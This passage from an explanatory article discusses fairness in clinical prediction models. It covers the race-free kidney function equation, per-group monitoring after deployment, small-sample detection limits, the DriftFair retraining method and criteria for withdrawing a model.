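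The strongest argument for keeping the attribute is that it can make predictions more accurate for every group, as it did in the source population of the worked example. It also lets a hospital correct the model when prevalences change. But the gain in accuracy lasts only as long as the link between the attribute and the outcome, and it doesn't always occur. Terespolsky and colleagues cite an evaluation of 12 tuberculosis systems in South Africa, in which adding information such as age, sex and work history slightly improved some systems but not others.

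Researchers have already tried removing race from a widely used medical formula. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and a standard US equation raised that estimate by about 16% for Black patients. An estimate that is too high makes the kidneys look healthier than they are, which can delay specialist care or a place on the transplant list. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker and colleagues, 2021) compares that equation with a new one that does not use race. The table gives the typical error of each in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

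| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| New, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race from the equation left the error for Black participants about the same size but reversed its direction, and it increased the error for other participants. The difference between the groups widened from about 3 units to 7.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. An estimate that is too low can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead doctors to reduce or withhold a drug. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to the equation without race made it more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups, which reduced the need to choose between the two kinds of error.

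Using race or sex to test and correct a model is easier to justify than using it as an input. Without the attribute, a hospital cannot measure a gap between groups or tell which group's risk estimates are wrong. As an input, the attribute is easiest to justify when its effect is likely to be the same everywhere, as with sex and breast cancer, or when the hospital can measure its link to the outcome locally and keep that measurement up to date. If the attribute stands in for unrecorded living conditions and the developer does not know where the model will be used, leaving it out is safer. The developer should still check for proxies and test whether leaving the attribute out makes risk estimates less accurate for some groups.

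### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes its transfer test can become unfair later as a hospital's patients, equipment and treatments change. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models that predict death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days of surgery, using data from 1.7 million operations on US veterans. The researchers trained the models on 2013 data and measured their performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Fairness gaps changed over time, both in the original models and in versions that the researchers kept updating.

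A hospital should track the same measures for each group as in the transfer test, together with some that do not require outcomes.

| Measure for each group | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual inputs | At once | Does not show whether predictions are wrong |
| Share of people flagged, and spread of scores | At once | Can change for harmless reasons |
| False-positive rate and calibration | Once outcomes are known | Treatment can prevent the predicted outcome |
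| True-positive rate | Once outcomes are known, including for people not flagged | The hospital may never find the cases that the model missed |

In the worked example, the hospital would get an early warning from a change in the share of group B that the model flags. That share rises from 6.2% to 15.1% when the illness becomes more common and falls to 4.4% when the signal weakens. The hospital cannot identify the cause from this figure alone, but it can investigate months before it has enough outcomes to measure errors.

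The outcomes needed to check a model may take a month to arrive, as with 30-day hospital readmissions, or years, as with loan repayment. They may also be incomplete. If doctors test only the people the model flags, they won't find most of the ill people it misses, and its true-positive rate will look better than it is. Testing a random sample of unflagged people from every group would correct this. When a flag leads to treatment that prevents the illness, a correct prediction can look like a false alarm, so the hospital also needs to record who was treated.

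Small groups make it hard to detect a change quickly. Suppose a hospital sees 20 ill Black patients each quarter and the model identifies 80% of them. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points for one quarter and about 9 for a full year. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 ill patients before the fall and as many after it, as in a transfer test. At 20 a quarter, collecting the second group alone would take more than three and a half years. Hospitals that use the same model can detect changes sooner by pooling their totals for each group, but they should also check each site's results, because the pooled average can hide a gap at one hospital.

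Frequent checks also cause false alarms. A hospital that makes 20 comparisons every quarter should expect about one false alarm each time, even if nothing has changed. It can wait for a second quarter of evidence before retraining a model over a small change. But if missed cases of a serious disease rise sharply, waiting another quarter could do more harm than a false alarm.

*DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes retraining a model only when a change in the population is likely to make it less fair. The system uses a decision tree to find groups for whom the model is often wrong, and marks those defined partly by sex or race. If these groups become more common, or a fairness measure gets worse, the system creates artificial examples of people in them and retrains the model. The decision tree could reveal problems in combinations of characteristics that nobody had listed.

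The evidence for the method is weak. Hulcelle and colleagues trained models on Californian census data to predict whether families owned or rented their homes, then applied them to other states. Retraining left accuracy unchanged at 82.1% and raised the equal opportunity score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.989 to 0.990. By this measure, there was almost no unfairness to repair. Many of the marked regions contained only about ten people, and the one for Florida contained three. A hospital that used such a system should set a minimum number of people before an alarm can lead to retraining.

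*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of diabetic kidney disease, recommends setting limits in advance and starting with the simplest update once the model crosses one. The hospital first adjusts the intercept and slope of the predicted risks ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the formula above), and retrains part or all of the model only if that is not enough. To protect fairness, the limits have to apply to each group as well as to the average.

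If the model is missing many more cases of a serious disease in one group and a safe alternative exists, such as the procedure the model replaced, the hospital should stop using the model while it investigates. It should withdraw the model permanently if no repair brings every group within the limits, or if some group would be better off without it. It should then tell the developer and other hospitals that use the model why it withdrew it, since those hospitals may have too few patients in a group to detect the same problem.

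Every repair changes the model, so before using the new version, the hospital has to repeat the transfer test on patients whose data was not used in the repair. In the intensive-care study, a correction that nearly closed the gap in the general units widened it in the cardiac units. In the study of veterans, updating the surgical models affected overall performance more than fairness. During periods when fairness was changing, updates restored it in some cases and widened the gaps in others.
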